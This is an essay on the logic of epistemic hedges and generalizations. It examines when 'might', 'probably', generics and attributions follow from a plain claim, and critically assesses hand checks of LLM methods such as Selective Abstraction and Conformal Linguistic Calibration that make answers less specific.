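"Might", "possibly" and "probably" are epistemic, meaning they relate a claim to a body of information. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality*, a claim is epistemically possible if the relevant information doesn't rule it out. Philosophers disagree about whose information is relevant. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Katie says Laura might be in the living room, but Julia knows Laura left for Hungary that morning. If only Katie's information counted, she would have been right. Yet when Julia corrects her, Katie naturally admits she was wrong, which suggests that the listener's information counts too.

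Whether a "may" statement is true sometimes seems to depend even on information that nobody has. In a 1967 example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says that a wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful reading would show that the ship sank at least thirty miles further south. Hacking judged the mate's statement false.

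In both examples *c* is false. When *c* is true, it matters much less whose information counts. Only truths can be known, so nobody's knowledge can rule out a true claim, even when it is pooled with other people's. If Laura is in the living room, then she might be there as far as Katie or anyone else knows.

The inference from *c* to "might *c*" can fail if the information that "might" depends on includes a falsehood. Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, calls it uncontroversial that whatever is true is also epistemically possible. But he notes that this principle would have to be given up if the relevant information were what the people in a conversation take for granted, since some of that may be false. If Katie and Julia both wrongly assume that Laura is on a plane, their assumptions rule out her being in the living room, even if she is there.

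### Rival accounts of "might" and "probably"

The linguist Angelika Kratzer analyzes these words using the set of possible worlds that the information leaves open. *Modality and Language* explains that her framework can also rank these worlds by how plausible or typical they are. Without a ranking, "might *c*" requires only that *c* be true in at least one open world. Holliday and Icard (2013) point out in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals* that it requires more with a ranking. Roughly, *c* must be true in at least one of the most plausible worlds.

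Suppose a Londoner hears hooves outside, and the animal is a zebra that has escaped from the zoo. Nothing the Londoner knows rules out a zebra, but in the most plausible worlds the animal is a horse. On the version of Kratzer's account that ranks worlds by plausibility, "It might be a zebra" is false, even though the animal is a zebra.

Kratzer's early account of likelihood compares worlds in the same way. One claim is at least as likely as another if, for every open world where the second is true, there is an equally or more plausible one where the first is true. Yalcin showed that this account gives bad results. If John holds one of a million raffle tickets, the account implies that he is at least as likely to win as to lose, because for every world in which someone else wins, there is an equally plausible one in which he wins.

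Adding up probabilities avoids this problem, because the other tickets' chances accumulate. On a threshold account, "probably *c*" is true if

P(*c* given the relevant information) > *t*.

Yalcin sets *t* at one half. *c* can be true and still fail the condition, since accurate information can make a true claim improbable, as with the die. The linguist Daniel Lassiter gives "might" a threshold too, though a lower one. If that threshold were 1 percent, "John might have won the raffle" would be false for someone who knew only the number of tickets, even if John had won.

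Setting the threshold for "might" at zero solves this unless there are infinitely many possibilities. *Epistemic Modal Credence* gives the example of an infinitely small dart thrown at the line between 0 and 1. The probability that it lands exactly on ½ is zero, but it could land there.

| Account | "Might *c*" is true if | Does *c* entail it? | "Probably *c*" is true if | Does *c* entail it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
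| Kratzer | *c* holds in at least one of the most plausible open worlds | Only if there is no ranking and the information is accurate | *c* ranks above its negation | No |
| Yalcin | *c* holds in at least one open world | Yes, if the information is accurate | *c* has a probability above ½ | No |
| Lassiter | *c* has a probability above a low threshold | No | *c* has a high probability | No |

Holliday and Icard show that an account of "probably" can avoid the raffle problem without numerical probabilities, by using a ranking in which shared possibilities cancel out. For example, "Brazil or Qatar will win the World Cup" is at least as likely as "The United States or Qatar will win" exactly when Brazil is at least as likely to win as the United States. The inference from *c* to "probably *c*" still fails, because any sensible ranking puts "not a six" above "a six".

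Readers also disagree about what probability a hedge stands for, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence a statement conveys as a spread of probabilities. At 60 percent confidence, "probably" may be accurate to one reader and an overstatement to another.

### Why "probably" can be a worse bet than the plain claim

In one sense of "follows", *c* does entail "probably *c*". Yalcin arrived at this sense through a puzzle. "It's not raining and it might be raining" sounds contradictory, perhaps because the speaker asserts something and then admits not knowing it. But "Suppose it's not raining and I don't know that it's not raining" is a reasonable request, while "Suppose it's not raining and it might be raining" is not. Yalcin concludes that "might" sets a condition that a body of information can meet or fail to meet, rather than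 describing anyone's ignorance.

He proposes a matching kind of entailment, called informational consequence. A body of information accepts a plain claim if the claim is true in every world the information leaves open. One claim informationally entails another if every body of information that accepts the first also accepts the second. By this standard, *c* entails "might *c*", "probably *c*" and even "must *c*", since information that leaves open only worlds where *c* is true gives *c* a probability of 1.

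That helps someone who is certain of *c*, but a model usually hedges because it isn't certain. In *Credence for Epistemic Discourse*, Santorio (2018) develops Moritz Schulz's objection that informational consequence can lead from a probable claim to an improbable one. Someone may be fairly confident that their friends are at home and still reject "They must be at home". *Epistemic Modal Credence* illustrates this with a burglar who has watched a house for hours. She is nearly sure it is empty, but she knows someone quiet could be inside, so she gives little credence to "The house must be empty". If she saw security footage that made her certain it was empty, she would accept both that it is empty and that it must be.

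The same problem affects "probably". A person who knows that the die is fair gives "It landed on six" a probability of one sixth and "It probably landed on six" a probability of zero. A model that gives Earhart's exact birth date a probability of 0.4 should not write "She was probably born on July 24, 1897", because it gives a probability of 0.6 to her being born on another date. It could write the sentence if its probability for that date were 0.8. A model needs to check its confidence before adding "probably", because "probably *c*" can be less likely than *c* even when *c* entails it.

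Some philosophers think the strict test doesn't apply to "probably *c*." According to MacFarlane, Sarah Moss holds that "It is likely to snow" sorts bodies of information rather than states of the world. Goldstein proves in *Triviality Results for Probabilistic Modals* that if believing "probably *p*" is simply having high confidence in *p*, as a popular view holds, then the meaning of "probably *p*" can't be a set of possible worlds. It would then make no sense to ask whether "probably *c*" is true in every world where *c* is. On either view, *c* doesn't guarantee "probably *c*."

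Even when "may" is accurate, readers can misunderstand whose doubt it expresses. Yalcin observes that "Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease" sounds like the result of research. He suggests that people judge such claims by what the relevant experts know. If a model adds "may" because it failed to retrieve a well-established result, readers may think the experts are unsure.

### Attribution and evidence

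"Researchers say that *c*" doesn't follow from *c*, because a claim can be true without any researcher having made it. The attributed claim doesn't entail *c* either, because researchers can be wrong. Adding the attribution requires a premise about who said what.

A model that summarizes a text usually has a source for the claim. If an economist wrote in 2019 that rents would fall, "One economist predicted in 2019 that rents would fall" is true whatever happened to rents. "Economists predict that rents will fall" doesn't follow, because it turns one person's old forecast into the current view of several people. When a model softens its own answer, it may have no source. "Historians say that Earhart was born on July 24, 1897" then makes a new factual claim, which could be false even if the date is right.

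Attributing a claim with the verb "proved" makes it stronger than the plain claim, though it may sound more careful. "Researchers proved that *c*" entails *c* and adds that researchers proved it, so it can't be more probable than *c*.

"There is evidence that *c*" doesn't follow from *c* either. The number of fish in a lake is either even or odd, so one of those two claims is true, but normally nobody has evidence for it. On a common definition, an observation *E* is evidence for *c* if it makes *c* more probable:

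P(*c* given *E*) > P(*c*).

A screening result that raises the probability of a disease from 1 percent to 10 percent is evidence of the disease, even though the patient probably doesn't have it.

The hedge "there is some evidence that" does follow if the source describes the evidence, as in "A large trial showed that the drug lowers blood pressure". It may still understate the case. "There is some evidence that smoking causes cancer" is true, but it suggests that the question is open.

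### Generics and default reasoning

A generic sentence, such as "Birds fly", makes a general claim about a kind of thing without a word like "all" or "most". Generics tolerate exceptions, so penguins don't make "Birds fly" false. But a generic isn't just a claim about the majority. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that "Canadians are right-handed" is false, although most Canadians are. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, although male ducks don't, and people accept "Pit bulls attack children" although few pit bulls do. Generics seem to express a regularity characteristic of the kind.

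"Most Canadians are right-handed" doesn't entail "Canadians are right-handed". Even "all" may not be enough to support the plain claim. If every mayor of a town so far has happened to be left-handed, it would be odd to conclude that mayors of that town are left-handed, because that suggests the job has something to do with it.

Replacing a count with a generic statement is even riskier. Suppose 63 of the 100 patients in a trial improved, and a summary reports that "patients improve on the drug". This overgeneralizes because it also covers patients outside the trial, and it would do so even if all 100 had improved. The generic may seem cautious because one patient who didn't improve wouldn't refute it.

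Generics matter because people use them to draw conclusions about individuals, which is called default reasoning. This reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion. Someone who concludes from "Birds fly" that a bird called Tweety flies should drop the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Two defaults can also conflict. If Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, nothing follows about whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. A doctor who reads that patients improve on the drug will expect the next patient to improve, and can't know without the count that more than a third did not.

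Changing a term in a generic is also unsafe. "Birds fly" doesn't entail "Penguins fly", although "All birds fly" would. Broadening the predicate can fail too. Every duck that lays eggs is female, but "Ducks lay eggs" is true and "Ducks are female" is false. A checker that treats generics as "all" statements, as many language models do, will approve rewrites that don't follow from the original claim.

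### How position changes a hedge

"The drug may not cause harm" is weaker than "The drug does not cause harm" because "may" hedges the whole negative claim. "It is not possible that the drug causes harm" also contains a word for possibility, but it is stronger than the plain claim because "not" applies to "possible" and rules out even the possibility of harm.

The same is true of hedges on quantities. "Not all the patients recovered" doesn't entail "It is not true that some of the patients recovered", which would mean that none did. "The village does not have exactly 50 inhabitants" doesn't entail "The village does not have about 50 inhabitants", since it may have 49.

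With "probably", the two positions of "not" are easy to confuse. "It will probably not rain" entails "It is not probable that it will rain", as long as the threshold for "probable" is at least one half. The second sentence does not entail the first, because if "probable" requires more than a 70 percent chance and the chance of rain is 50 percent, neither rain nor a dry day is probable.

A hedge may cover only one part of a two-part sentence. Suppose a model changes "The drug lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes" to "The drug lowers blood pressure and may prevent strokes". If it assigns the blood pressure claim a probability of only 60 percent, the new sentence is at most 60 percent probable, however cautious the part about strokes is.

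Combining two hedged claims can also produce a claim stronger than they support. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) includes this among the invalid inferences in its test for language models. If Savir will probably be at a party and Ashwin will probably be there, it doesn't follow that both will probably be there. If each has a 60 percent chance of attending, the chance that both attend can be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, and it is 36 percent if their decisions are independent. If both will probably be there, however, it does follow that each of them probably will.

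Neither "X does not cause Y" nor "There is no evidence that X causes Y" entails the other, although people often treat the second as a more careful version of the first. A small early study may have linked X to Y even though X does not cause Y, in which case there is some evidence, but it is misleading. And if nobody has studied the question, there may be no evidence even though X does cause Y. The second claim is also a sweeping one, since it covers all the available evidence. "This trial found no evidence that X causes Y" is narrower, and anyone can check it against the trial.

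The table covers hedges on a claim that is not itself under a negation or another word that reverses the direction of entailment.

| Hedge | Does it follow? | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| "might *c*" or "possibly *c*" for *c* | Usually | The relevant information contains nothing false, and "might" doesn't also require *c* to be plausible |
| "probably *c*" for *c* | No | The relevant information must make *c* probable enough |
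| "some" for "all" | Yes | The group has at least one member; the rewrite suggests "not all" |
| "about 50" for "50" | Yes | "50" means exactly 50, not at least 50 |
| "often" for "always" | Usually | There are enough occasions, if "often" means many times |
| "tends to" for a record of past cases | No | The pattern must extend beyond those cases |
| "researchers say *c*" for *c* | No | Researchers must have said it |
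| "there is evidence that *c*" for *c* | No | Evidence for *c* must exist |
| "there is no evidence that *c*" for "not *c*" | No | There must not be even weak or misleading evidence for *c* |
| a generic for "all" | Usually | The pattern is characteristic of the kind, not a coincidence |
| a generic for "most" or a count | No | There must be separate support for a characteristic pattern |

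## Hand checks of generalizations written by language models

Developers can instruct a model to write only generalizations that follow from the original claim, but the model may fail to do so. Goren and colleagues included this instruction in a method called Selective Abstraction, which makes a model's answer vaguer wherever the model's confidence is low. Their hand check of a sample of the generalizations is the most direct evidence so far of how often such an instruction works.

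### How Selective Abstraction rewrites an answer

After a model has answered a question, the method takes five steps:

1. The model splits its answer into atomic claims, which are short standalone statements of one fact each. Every claim has the form [entity] [fact], as in "[Jennifer Coolidge] [is an actress]".
2. The model rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim that scores below a chosen threshold, the model writes a sequence of more and more general claims.
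4. The model scores every claim in the sequence, and the method selects the most specific one that scores above the threshold. If none does, it drops the claim.
5. The model turns the selected claims back into a coherent text.

The prompt for the third step requires each new statement to be "logically implied by the previous one". The model may change only one detail at a time and may not change the entity. It must give a reason for each change and stop when the next one would make the statement trivial. One example in the prompt generalizes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland" to "born in Poland" and then to "born in Europe". Another generalizes March 3, 1920 to March 1920, then to 1920, the 1920s and the 20th century.

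When the model scores a sequence, its input includes the score it gave the original claim. The prompt also specifies that any statement that must be true whenever the original is true should score at least as high. This builds in the inequality P(g) ≥ P(s), so rising scores are not independent evidence that the sequence is sound. If the model mistakenly judges that a rewrite follows from the original, the same mistake will raise the rewrite's score.

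### Gains over deleting doubtful claims

The simplest alternative is to delete every claim that scores below the threshold. Goren and colleagues compare the two methods on risk and coverage. Risk is the share of claims in a text for which an automated agent finds no support on Wikipedia. Coverage is the share of the original information that remains:

coverage = total information in the new claims / total information in the original claims.

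Their information measure gives a claim a higher score when fewer entities in Wikidata fit it. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28, so replacing London with England keeps about 70 percent of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

Raising the threshold lowers both risk and coverage. In an answer by the model Qwen3 about the 1967 outbreak of Marburg virus, 26 percent of the original claims lacked support. A threshold of 90 reduced this to 14 percent and kept 83 percent of the information. A threshold of 98 reduced it to 6 percent but kept less than half of the information.

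Goren and colleagues averaged the risk over all levels of coverage to compare the methods across all thresholds. They tested five models on 36 requests for biographies and 76 questions about other subjects. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for how much lower the average risk was with generalization than with deletion.

| Model | Biographies | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29–42% lower | 7–19% lower |
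| gpt-oss-120b | 24–29% lower | 18–23% lower |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14–19% lower | 12–16% lower |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 12–17% lower | 9–13% lower |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 8–13% lower | 8–12% lower |

Generalizing beat deleting in every case. A stronger baseline was a prompt that asks the model to revise each doubtful claim once, with no sequence and no rule about entailment. Selective Abstraction clearly beat this baseline in nine of the ten comparisons, but often by only a few percent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rewriting claims one by one, whether or not each rewrite follows from the original.

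These results don't show that the models followed the entailment rule. Replacing a doubtful birth date with a true statement about the person's job lowers the risk just as a proper generalization would.

The information scores are also rough. When a person estimated the counts for 100 claims, the resulting scores differed from the Wikidata scores by 0.11 on average, about the same as the difference between the scores for "London" and "England". The errors mostly canceled out, with an average signed difference of 0.005, so coverage is more reliable for a long text than for a single claim.

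Lower risk doesn't always make an answer more useful. Goren and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare 100 pairs of original and generalized answers, without labels showing which was which. It chose the generalized answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and the other 21 were ties. But for answers by GPT-5.2, it chose the original 12 times and the generalized version only 3 times. In many of those pairs, the two answers were about equally correct and the original had more detail.

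### From single steps to whole sequences

For the hand check, Goren and colleagues drew 150 sequences at random from all the models and both sets of questions. The sequences contained 582 steps, and each step received one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Less specific than the previous claim and entailed by it | 560 | 96.2% |
| Sideways | Changes a different part of the claim, with unclear entailment | 15 | 2.6% |
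| Invalid | Not implied by the previous claim | 7 | 1.2% |

A published answer about life under half of Earth's gravity, which was not part of this check, contains a generalization that doesn't seem to follow from the original claim. It generalizes the prediction that basketball hoops "might be raised" to the prediction that they "might become adjustable", but builders could raise a hoop and fix it permanently at the new height.

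A strict checker should reject sideways steps along with invalid ones, because nobody has shown that they follow. That makes 22 defective steps out of 582, or 3.8 percent. But a sequence has about 3.9 steps on average (582/150), and one defective step can spoil everything after it. If errors occur independently, the chance that a sequence of average length contains at least one is

1 − (560/582)^3.88 ≈ 0.14.

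The actual share can't have been much higher, because 22 defective steps can affect at most 22 of the 150 sequences (14.7 percent), and fewer if some sequences contain more than one. The sample is also fairly small, so it is consistent with an error rate per step of about 2.5 to 5.7 percent, which corresponds to 9 to 20 percent of sequences.

The method uses only one claim from each sequence, so only the steps leading to that claim matter:

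| Steps from the original claim | Chance of at least one defective step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 10.9% |
| 4 | 14.3% |
| 6 | 20.6% |

If a biography contains 20 doubtful claims and the method replaces each with the claim two steps down, we should expect one or two of the replacements to depend on a defective step. A higher threshold usually selects claims further down, so replacements made at the most cautious settings depend on the most steps, any of which could be defective.

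Average sequence length also varies by model, from 3.1 levels for Qwen3-4B on general questions to 5.7 for gpt-oss-120b on biographies. At the same error rate per step, 11 percent of the shorter sequences and 20 percent of the longer ones would contain a defect. The real difference may be smaller, since a model that takes smaller steps may get more of them right.

The final claim in a sequence can also follow from the original even if an earlier one doesn't. If a model changes "born in May 1897" to "born in the summer of 1897" and then to "born in 1897", only the last claim follows from the original. So the share of sequences whose final claim doesn't follow is probably lower than 14 percent.

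### Negation and other gaps in the check

The [entity] [fact] format makes the task easier because most such claims affirm something about one named person or thing, as in "Marie Curie was born in ___". The gap is in an upward-monotone context, so a claim with a broader term there follows from the original. Broadening a term under a negation produces errors.

The published Marburg answer seems to contain a generalization that goes beyond the original claim. The original claim is that the disease "did not become a global pandemic", and the generalized version is that the outbreak "did not spread globally". A disease can spread to several continents without causing a pandemic, so the second claim doesn't follow from the first, though it may well be true.

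Goren and colleagues don't report separate results for claims with negations, quantifiers or superlatives, and a random sample would contain few of them. If one claim in twenty had a negation, for example, only seven or eight of the 150 sequences would contain one. The figure of 96.2 percent is therefore good evidence only about simple positive claims.

Goren and colleagues also labeled the steps themselves and don't report a second annotator, so we can't tell how many of the 560 valid steps another person would have rejected. We also can't tell whether the labels reflect strict entailment or what a reader would naturally infer.

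Another hand check covered phrases in court documents rather than standalone claims. In *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks*, Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024) used Mistral 7B to remove personal details from European Court of Human Rights documents. The model generates five replacements for each identifying phrase, ordered from specific to general. For example, "Catholic" might become "Christian" or "believer in a particular faith". The model then guesses the original phrase from the edited document, and the method picks the most specific replacement that doesn't lead the model to the original. Pilán and colleagues checked by hand how truthful and how general the replacements were. They report that their method preserves truth better than Presidio, a Microsoft tool that can have a language model invent substitutes. This is a weak comparison, because Presidio's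 substitutes only have to be of the same type as the original, such as one place for another.

Pilán and colleagues call a replacement truthful if its meaning covers that of the original phrase. A replacement can pass this test and still produce a sentence that doesn't follow from the original. "Christian" covers "Catholic", but "The applicant is not a Catholic" doesn't entail "The applicant is not a Christian". Their method chooses a replacement the first time an entity appears and reuses it for later mentions, so a replacement that is safe in one sentence could appear under a negation in another.

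### Places and dates that depend on history

Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, when the city was under Russian rule and there was no independent Polish state. The prompt for Selective Abstraction contains a generalization of her birthplace to "born in Poland", with the justification that Warsaw "is a city in Poland". That is true now, but whether Curie was born in Poland depends on what "Poland" means. The claim is true if it means the land within today's borders or the historical homeland of the Poles, but false if it means an independent country that existed at the time.

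The step in the prompt is still valid because the original claim already says "Warsaw, Poland", and "Poland" can keep whatever meaning it had there after the model deletes "Warsaw". But a model that copies the reasoning will also apply it to claims that name only a city, which need an extra premise about where the borders were. Immanuel Kant was born in 1724 in Königsberg, which is now the Russian city of Kaliningrad. The same reasoning would imply that he was born in Russia, although Königsberg was then in Prussia.

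A model can easily generalize "born in Warsaw" in two ways without naming the wrong country. It can write "born in what is now Poland", which takes only a current map to confirm, or "born in Europe", since Warsaw has been in Europe under every government. It could also name the country that ruled the city at the time, but then it has to know the history.

This matters because biographies often mention birthplaces. An annotator who thinks of today's borders will accept a step that a historian might reject. Goren and colleagues wrote the Warsaw example and also labeled the steps, so they may have counted some such steps as valid.

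Generalizing dates can also introduce errors, though it looks safer because it seems to take only arithmetic. For example, the year 1900 belongs to the 19th century by the strict count, and "the 1900s" can mean a decade or a century. Pilán and colleagues use fixed rules for dates in standard formats, such as dropping the day and keeping the month and year.

George Washington was born on February 11, 1731, according to the calendar then used in Virginia, which started the new year on March 25. His birth date in the modern calendar is February 22, 1732. If a model shortens the older date to "1731", that step is valid only if the reader knows which calendar the date uses.

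### What happens when the model rebuilds the text

The hand check covered the sequences but not the final step, in which the model turns the selected claims back into prose. The prompt for that step forbids new facts, but it lets the model reorder claims and leave out vague ones. Goren and colleagues tested this step separately on 500 rebuilt answers. GPT-5.6 Sol judged three times whether each selected claim had survived, and the majority decided:

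| Outcome | Selected claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully preserved | 23,376 | 95.56% |
| Partly preserved | 500 | 2.04% |
| Omitted | 524 | 2.14% |
| Distorted | 46 | 0.19% |

They also found that the rebuilt answers contained between 95 and 104 percent as much information as the selected claims, depending on the model.

Neither test shows whether the model added anything. The judges checked whether each selected claim appeared in the text, but not whether the text made claims that weren't on the list. The information total could stay near 100 percent if the model lost one claim and invented another. Goren and colleagues suggest that the figure above 100 percent may simply come from splitting the text into claims a second time.

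A test for additions would have to work in the other direction. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) describes one for writing in general. A model receives a list of claims and must write a text that makes no claims unsupported by the list. The benchmark covers eight kinds of writing, including summaries and biographies, but doesn't test Selective Abstraction.

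Generalizing one claim can also make another claim unclear. If a model generalizes the name of a film, for example, a later claim about "the film" may become hard to interpret. Goren and colleagues checked for this by hand in ten biographies with 619 claims. They found 114 cases in which one claim depended on another, and generalizing made the dependent claim too vague to interpret in only four of them.

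The published answers show how rebuilding a text can change its meaning. Goren and colleagues chose which answers to publish, so these can't be used to estimate how common each kind of error is. The table compares passages from the original answers with the generalized versions.

| Subject | Original answer | Generalized answer | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film director George Cukor | Born on August 4, 1899 | Born in the 1890s | Yes |
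| Ice Bucket Challenge | Takes under 30 seconds | Takes under a minute | Yes |
| Football player Darrius Heyward-Bey | Over 100 receptions for one team | Over 100 receptions in his career | Yes |
| Heyward-Bey | Inconsistency and injuries limited his production | He was not a standout player | No |
| Cukor | He directed Katharine Hepburn in *Woman of the Year* | A film gave Hepburn "the role of Woman of the Year" | No |
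| Marburg virus | A fatality rate of at least 20 percent | A double-digit fatality rate | No, since the rate could be 100 percent |
| Marburg virus | Nothing about how deadly later outbreaks were | Later outbreaks had very high fatality rates | No |
| Marburg virus | 31 cases, "including six in Europe" | 31 cases in Europe | No |

The method worked as intended on Cukor's birth date. He was born on July 7, 1899, so the model replaced the false date with the correct decade.

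In the last row, the original reports 31 cases, six of them in Europe, while the rewrite places all 31 there. This could have happened even if the model generalized each claim validly. The model might have split the original into "The outbreak produced 31 confirmed cases" and "The outbreak produced six cases in Europe", and then generalized the second claim to "The outbreak produced cases in Europe". The first claim and the generalized second claim both follow from the original, but a model that merges them could easily write "31 confirmed cases in Europe", which doesn't follow. The published texts don't show the intermediate claims, so the error may have arisen in another way.

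The rewrite may nevertheless be closer to the truth, because the only two outbreak sites the original names, Marburg and Belgrade, are both in Europe. The same answer also improved when "named after Germany" became "named after the German city of Marburg", which is correct and more specific. Such changes are welcome when a model is revising its own answer, but they are new claims and need their own evidence.

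Rebuilding can also mislead without adding anything false. In the original answer, the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, raised $115 million in eight weeks and "an additional $2.8 million" during the 2010s. The generalized version includes only the $2.8 million. Strictly speaking, the claim follows, because a campaign that raised far more did raise $2.8 million. But most readers will take $2.8 million as the total, which is about one fortieth of what the original reported.

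## Accuracy tests and statistical guarantees for less specific answers

Checking by hand whether each generalization follows from the original claim takes a long time, so researchers more often measure how many of a model's vaguer answers are correct. Some methods also offer a statistical guarantee that the error rate will stay below a chosen limit. But these tests measure only correctness, and a vaguer answer can be correct without following from the original claim.

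### How Conformal Linguistic Calibration makes an answer vaguer

Conformal Linguistic Calibration, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, softens short answers to factual questions. It builds on conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that replace a single prediction with a set of answers large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The new method puts such a set into words:

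1. A model answers the same question many times. In the experiments, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, gave 100 answers to each question.
2. A language model lists the distinct answers, so that "New York City" and "NYC" count as one. The method then counts how many samples gave each answer and treats the most frequent as the original answer.
3. The method starts with a set that contains only the original answer and adds other answers to it, closest in meaning first. This produces a series of nested sets, each containing the one before.
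4. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that fits the answers inside the set and none of the answers outside it.
5. A threshold determines which claim the user sees. If it is 60, the user sees the claim for the smallest set that accounts for at least 60 of the 100 samples.

The third step ignores how often each answer appears. If most samples date Brexit to 2020, some to 2016 and a few to 2019, the method adds 2019 before 2016, because a short phrase can cover 2019 and 2020 without also covering 2016.

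For the fourth step, the prompt describes a person who thinks that the best football player of all time is Pelé, Maradona or Messi, and not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff. The example answer is that this person believes the best player "comes from South America". Jiang and colleagues present the sets as someone's beliefs because GPT-4o tended to ignore false answers when the prompt presented them as facts. The prompt also tells GPT-4o not to correct mistakes. This makes sense if the claim is meant to follow from the original answer, which may be false.

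### What Learn-Then-Test guarantees

To choose the threshold, the method uses Learn-Then-Test, a procedure that Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced in 2021. It needs a calibration set, meaning a sample of questions with known answers. Write R(λ) for the share of all such questions that the system would get wrong with threshold λ, and ε for the largest share that its developer will accept. For each threshold, the procedure starts by assuming that R(λ) is greater than ε. It approves the threshold only if the calibration results would be very surprising under that assumption. The guarantee is

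P(R(λ) ≤ ε for every approved λ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is a small probability, chosen in advance, that the calibration questions happened to be misleading.

Suppose a developer accepts an error rate of 60 percent and has 2,000 calibration questions. If a threshold of 70 produces 1,100 wrong answers, the procedure can approve it, because a system with a true error rate of 60 percent would make so few errors less than once in 100,000 tries. If a threshold of 65 produces 1,190 wrong answers, the procedure rejects it even though the observed error rate is below 60 percent, because a system with a true rate of 60 percent would do that well about a third of the time. The procedure has to be strict because it tests up to 100 thresholds, and some could otherwise pass by luck.

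Simpler conformal methods assume that errors never become more common as the answer sets grow. This would be safe if each claim entailed the next, vaguer one. Jiang and colleagues chose Learn-Then-Test partly because they couldn't ensure this. The guarantee therefore holds whether or not the rewrites follow from the original answers.

The guarantee covers the average over questions like those in the calibration set. A system that is 90 percent accurate on average could answer 95 percent of questions about places correctly but only 70 percent of questions about people, if four fifths of the questions were about places and the rest about people. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a different kind of text, such as biographies.

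### Results on SimpleQA and Natural Questions

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and on Natural Questions, a set of questions from real Google searches. On both sets, accuracy rose as the answers became vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range on questions not used for calibration.

As Llama 3 8B's answers to SimpleQA questions became vaguer, they eventually became more accurate than those of GPT-4o, a much stronger model that got 38.2 percent right. But Llama's vaguer answers only had to fit the exact answer, which GPT-4o had to give. In Jiang and colleagues' preprint, the accepted error rates for SimpleQA ranged from 55 to 95 percent, so even the strictest guarantee was for only 45 percent accuracy.

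The main alternative to generalizing was to refuse the questions on which the samples agreed least. On SimpleQA, generalizing gave much higher accuracy than refusing because the model had few confident answers. On Natural Questions, refusing more often didn't steadily improve accuracy. The comparison matched a system that refuses, for example, 40 percent of questions with one whose claims cover 40 percent of the samples on average, but the two don't necessarily withhold the same amount of information.

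In one example of a gain in accuracy, the model was asked where the Yiddish singer Pepi Litman was born and answered "Kyiv". The first vaguer version, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong because she was born in Ternopil, in the west of the country. The next version dropped "central or eastern" and counted as correct. Both versions follow from "Kyiv" with some background knowledge about the city, but the last one is true only if Ternopil is a "major" center, which is a matter of opinion.

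Test accuracy stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, which shows only that the thresholds were no more cautious than necessary. Jiang and colleagues take it as a sign that the method avoids trivially true answers, but a system could reach exactly 40 percent accuracy by answering "something" to 40 percent of the questions and giving wrong answers to the rest.

A separate test gives better evidence that the answers weren't trivial. It estimated how surprising each claim would be to someone who had read only the question. This measure of information fell smoothly as the threshold rose. When Jiang and colleagues asked Llama to make its answers less specific, it often replaced names with "someone" or "something". So the method controls vagueness better than a plain instruction. But a claim can be surprising without following from the original answer or being true.

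### Why nested sets don't ensure entailment

The method's theory connects nested sets with entailment through a definition. A claim *describes* a set of possible worlds if it is true in every world in the set and false in every world outside it. Jiang and colleagues prove the following theorem:

If b₁ describes V₁, b₂ describes V₂, and b₁ entails b₂, then V₁ ⊆ V₂.

To prove this, suppose some world is in V₁ but not in V₂. Then b₁ is true there, because b₁ describes V₁, and b₂ is true there too, because b₁ entails b₂. But b₂ describes V₂, so it is false in every world outside V₂, which is a contradiction.

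The theorem shows that entailment between claims implies nested sets. Because the method starts with nested sets and produces claims from them, it needs the converse, which also holds. If V₁ is contained in V₂, then any world where b₁ is true is in V₁ and therefore in V₂, so b₂ is also true there. Both arguments assume that each claim describes its set, and the method relies on GPT-4o to ensure this.

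GPT-4o will rarely describe a set exactly. "The best player comes from South America" would also be true if the best player were Garrincha, a Brazilian who isn't in the set. This makes the claim less informative than it could be, but it still follows from "The best player is Pelé", given that Pelé came from South America. A claim that leaves out one of the answers in the set is a more serious problem. If it leaves out the original answer, the claim doesn't follow from that answer.

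Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt doesn't guarantee entailment between the claims. In a small check by hand, one of them read the claims for about 50 SimpleQA questions and marked which of the sampled answers each claim covered. Precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.91. By the usual definitions, this means that 81 percent of the answers the claims covered were ones they were meant to cover, and that they covered 91 percent of all the answers they were meant to.

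These figures pool all the answers in a set, so they don't show how often a claim failed to cover the original answer. The check also left out two questions because their claims, such as that a surname is "traditional", were too subjective to judge. A strict checker would have to reject such claims, since nobody can establish that they follow from the original answer.

### How a rewrite can count as correct without following

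Jiang and colleagues also used the method's output to train Llama to rewrite a claim in one step. This is the model that turned Miguel Díaz's birth date into "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which doesn't follow from the date. The published version of the paper omits this example but includes others from the same model. The table shows a selection of the model's rewrites, some slightly shortened.

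| Source claim | Rewrite | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Tadashi Imai died in 1999 | He died sometime between the 1960s and 2000 | Yes |
| Tim Whitnall was born on May 12, 1954 | He was born on the 12th of a month in 1954 | Yes |
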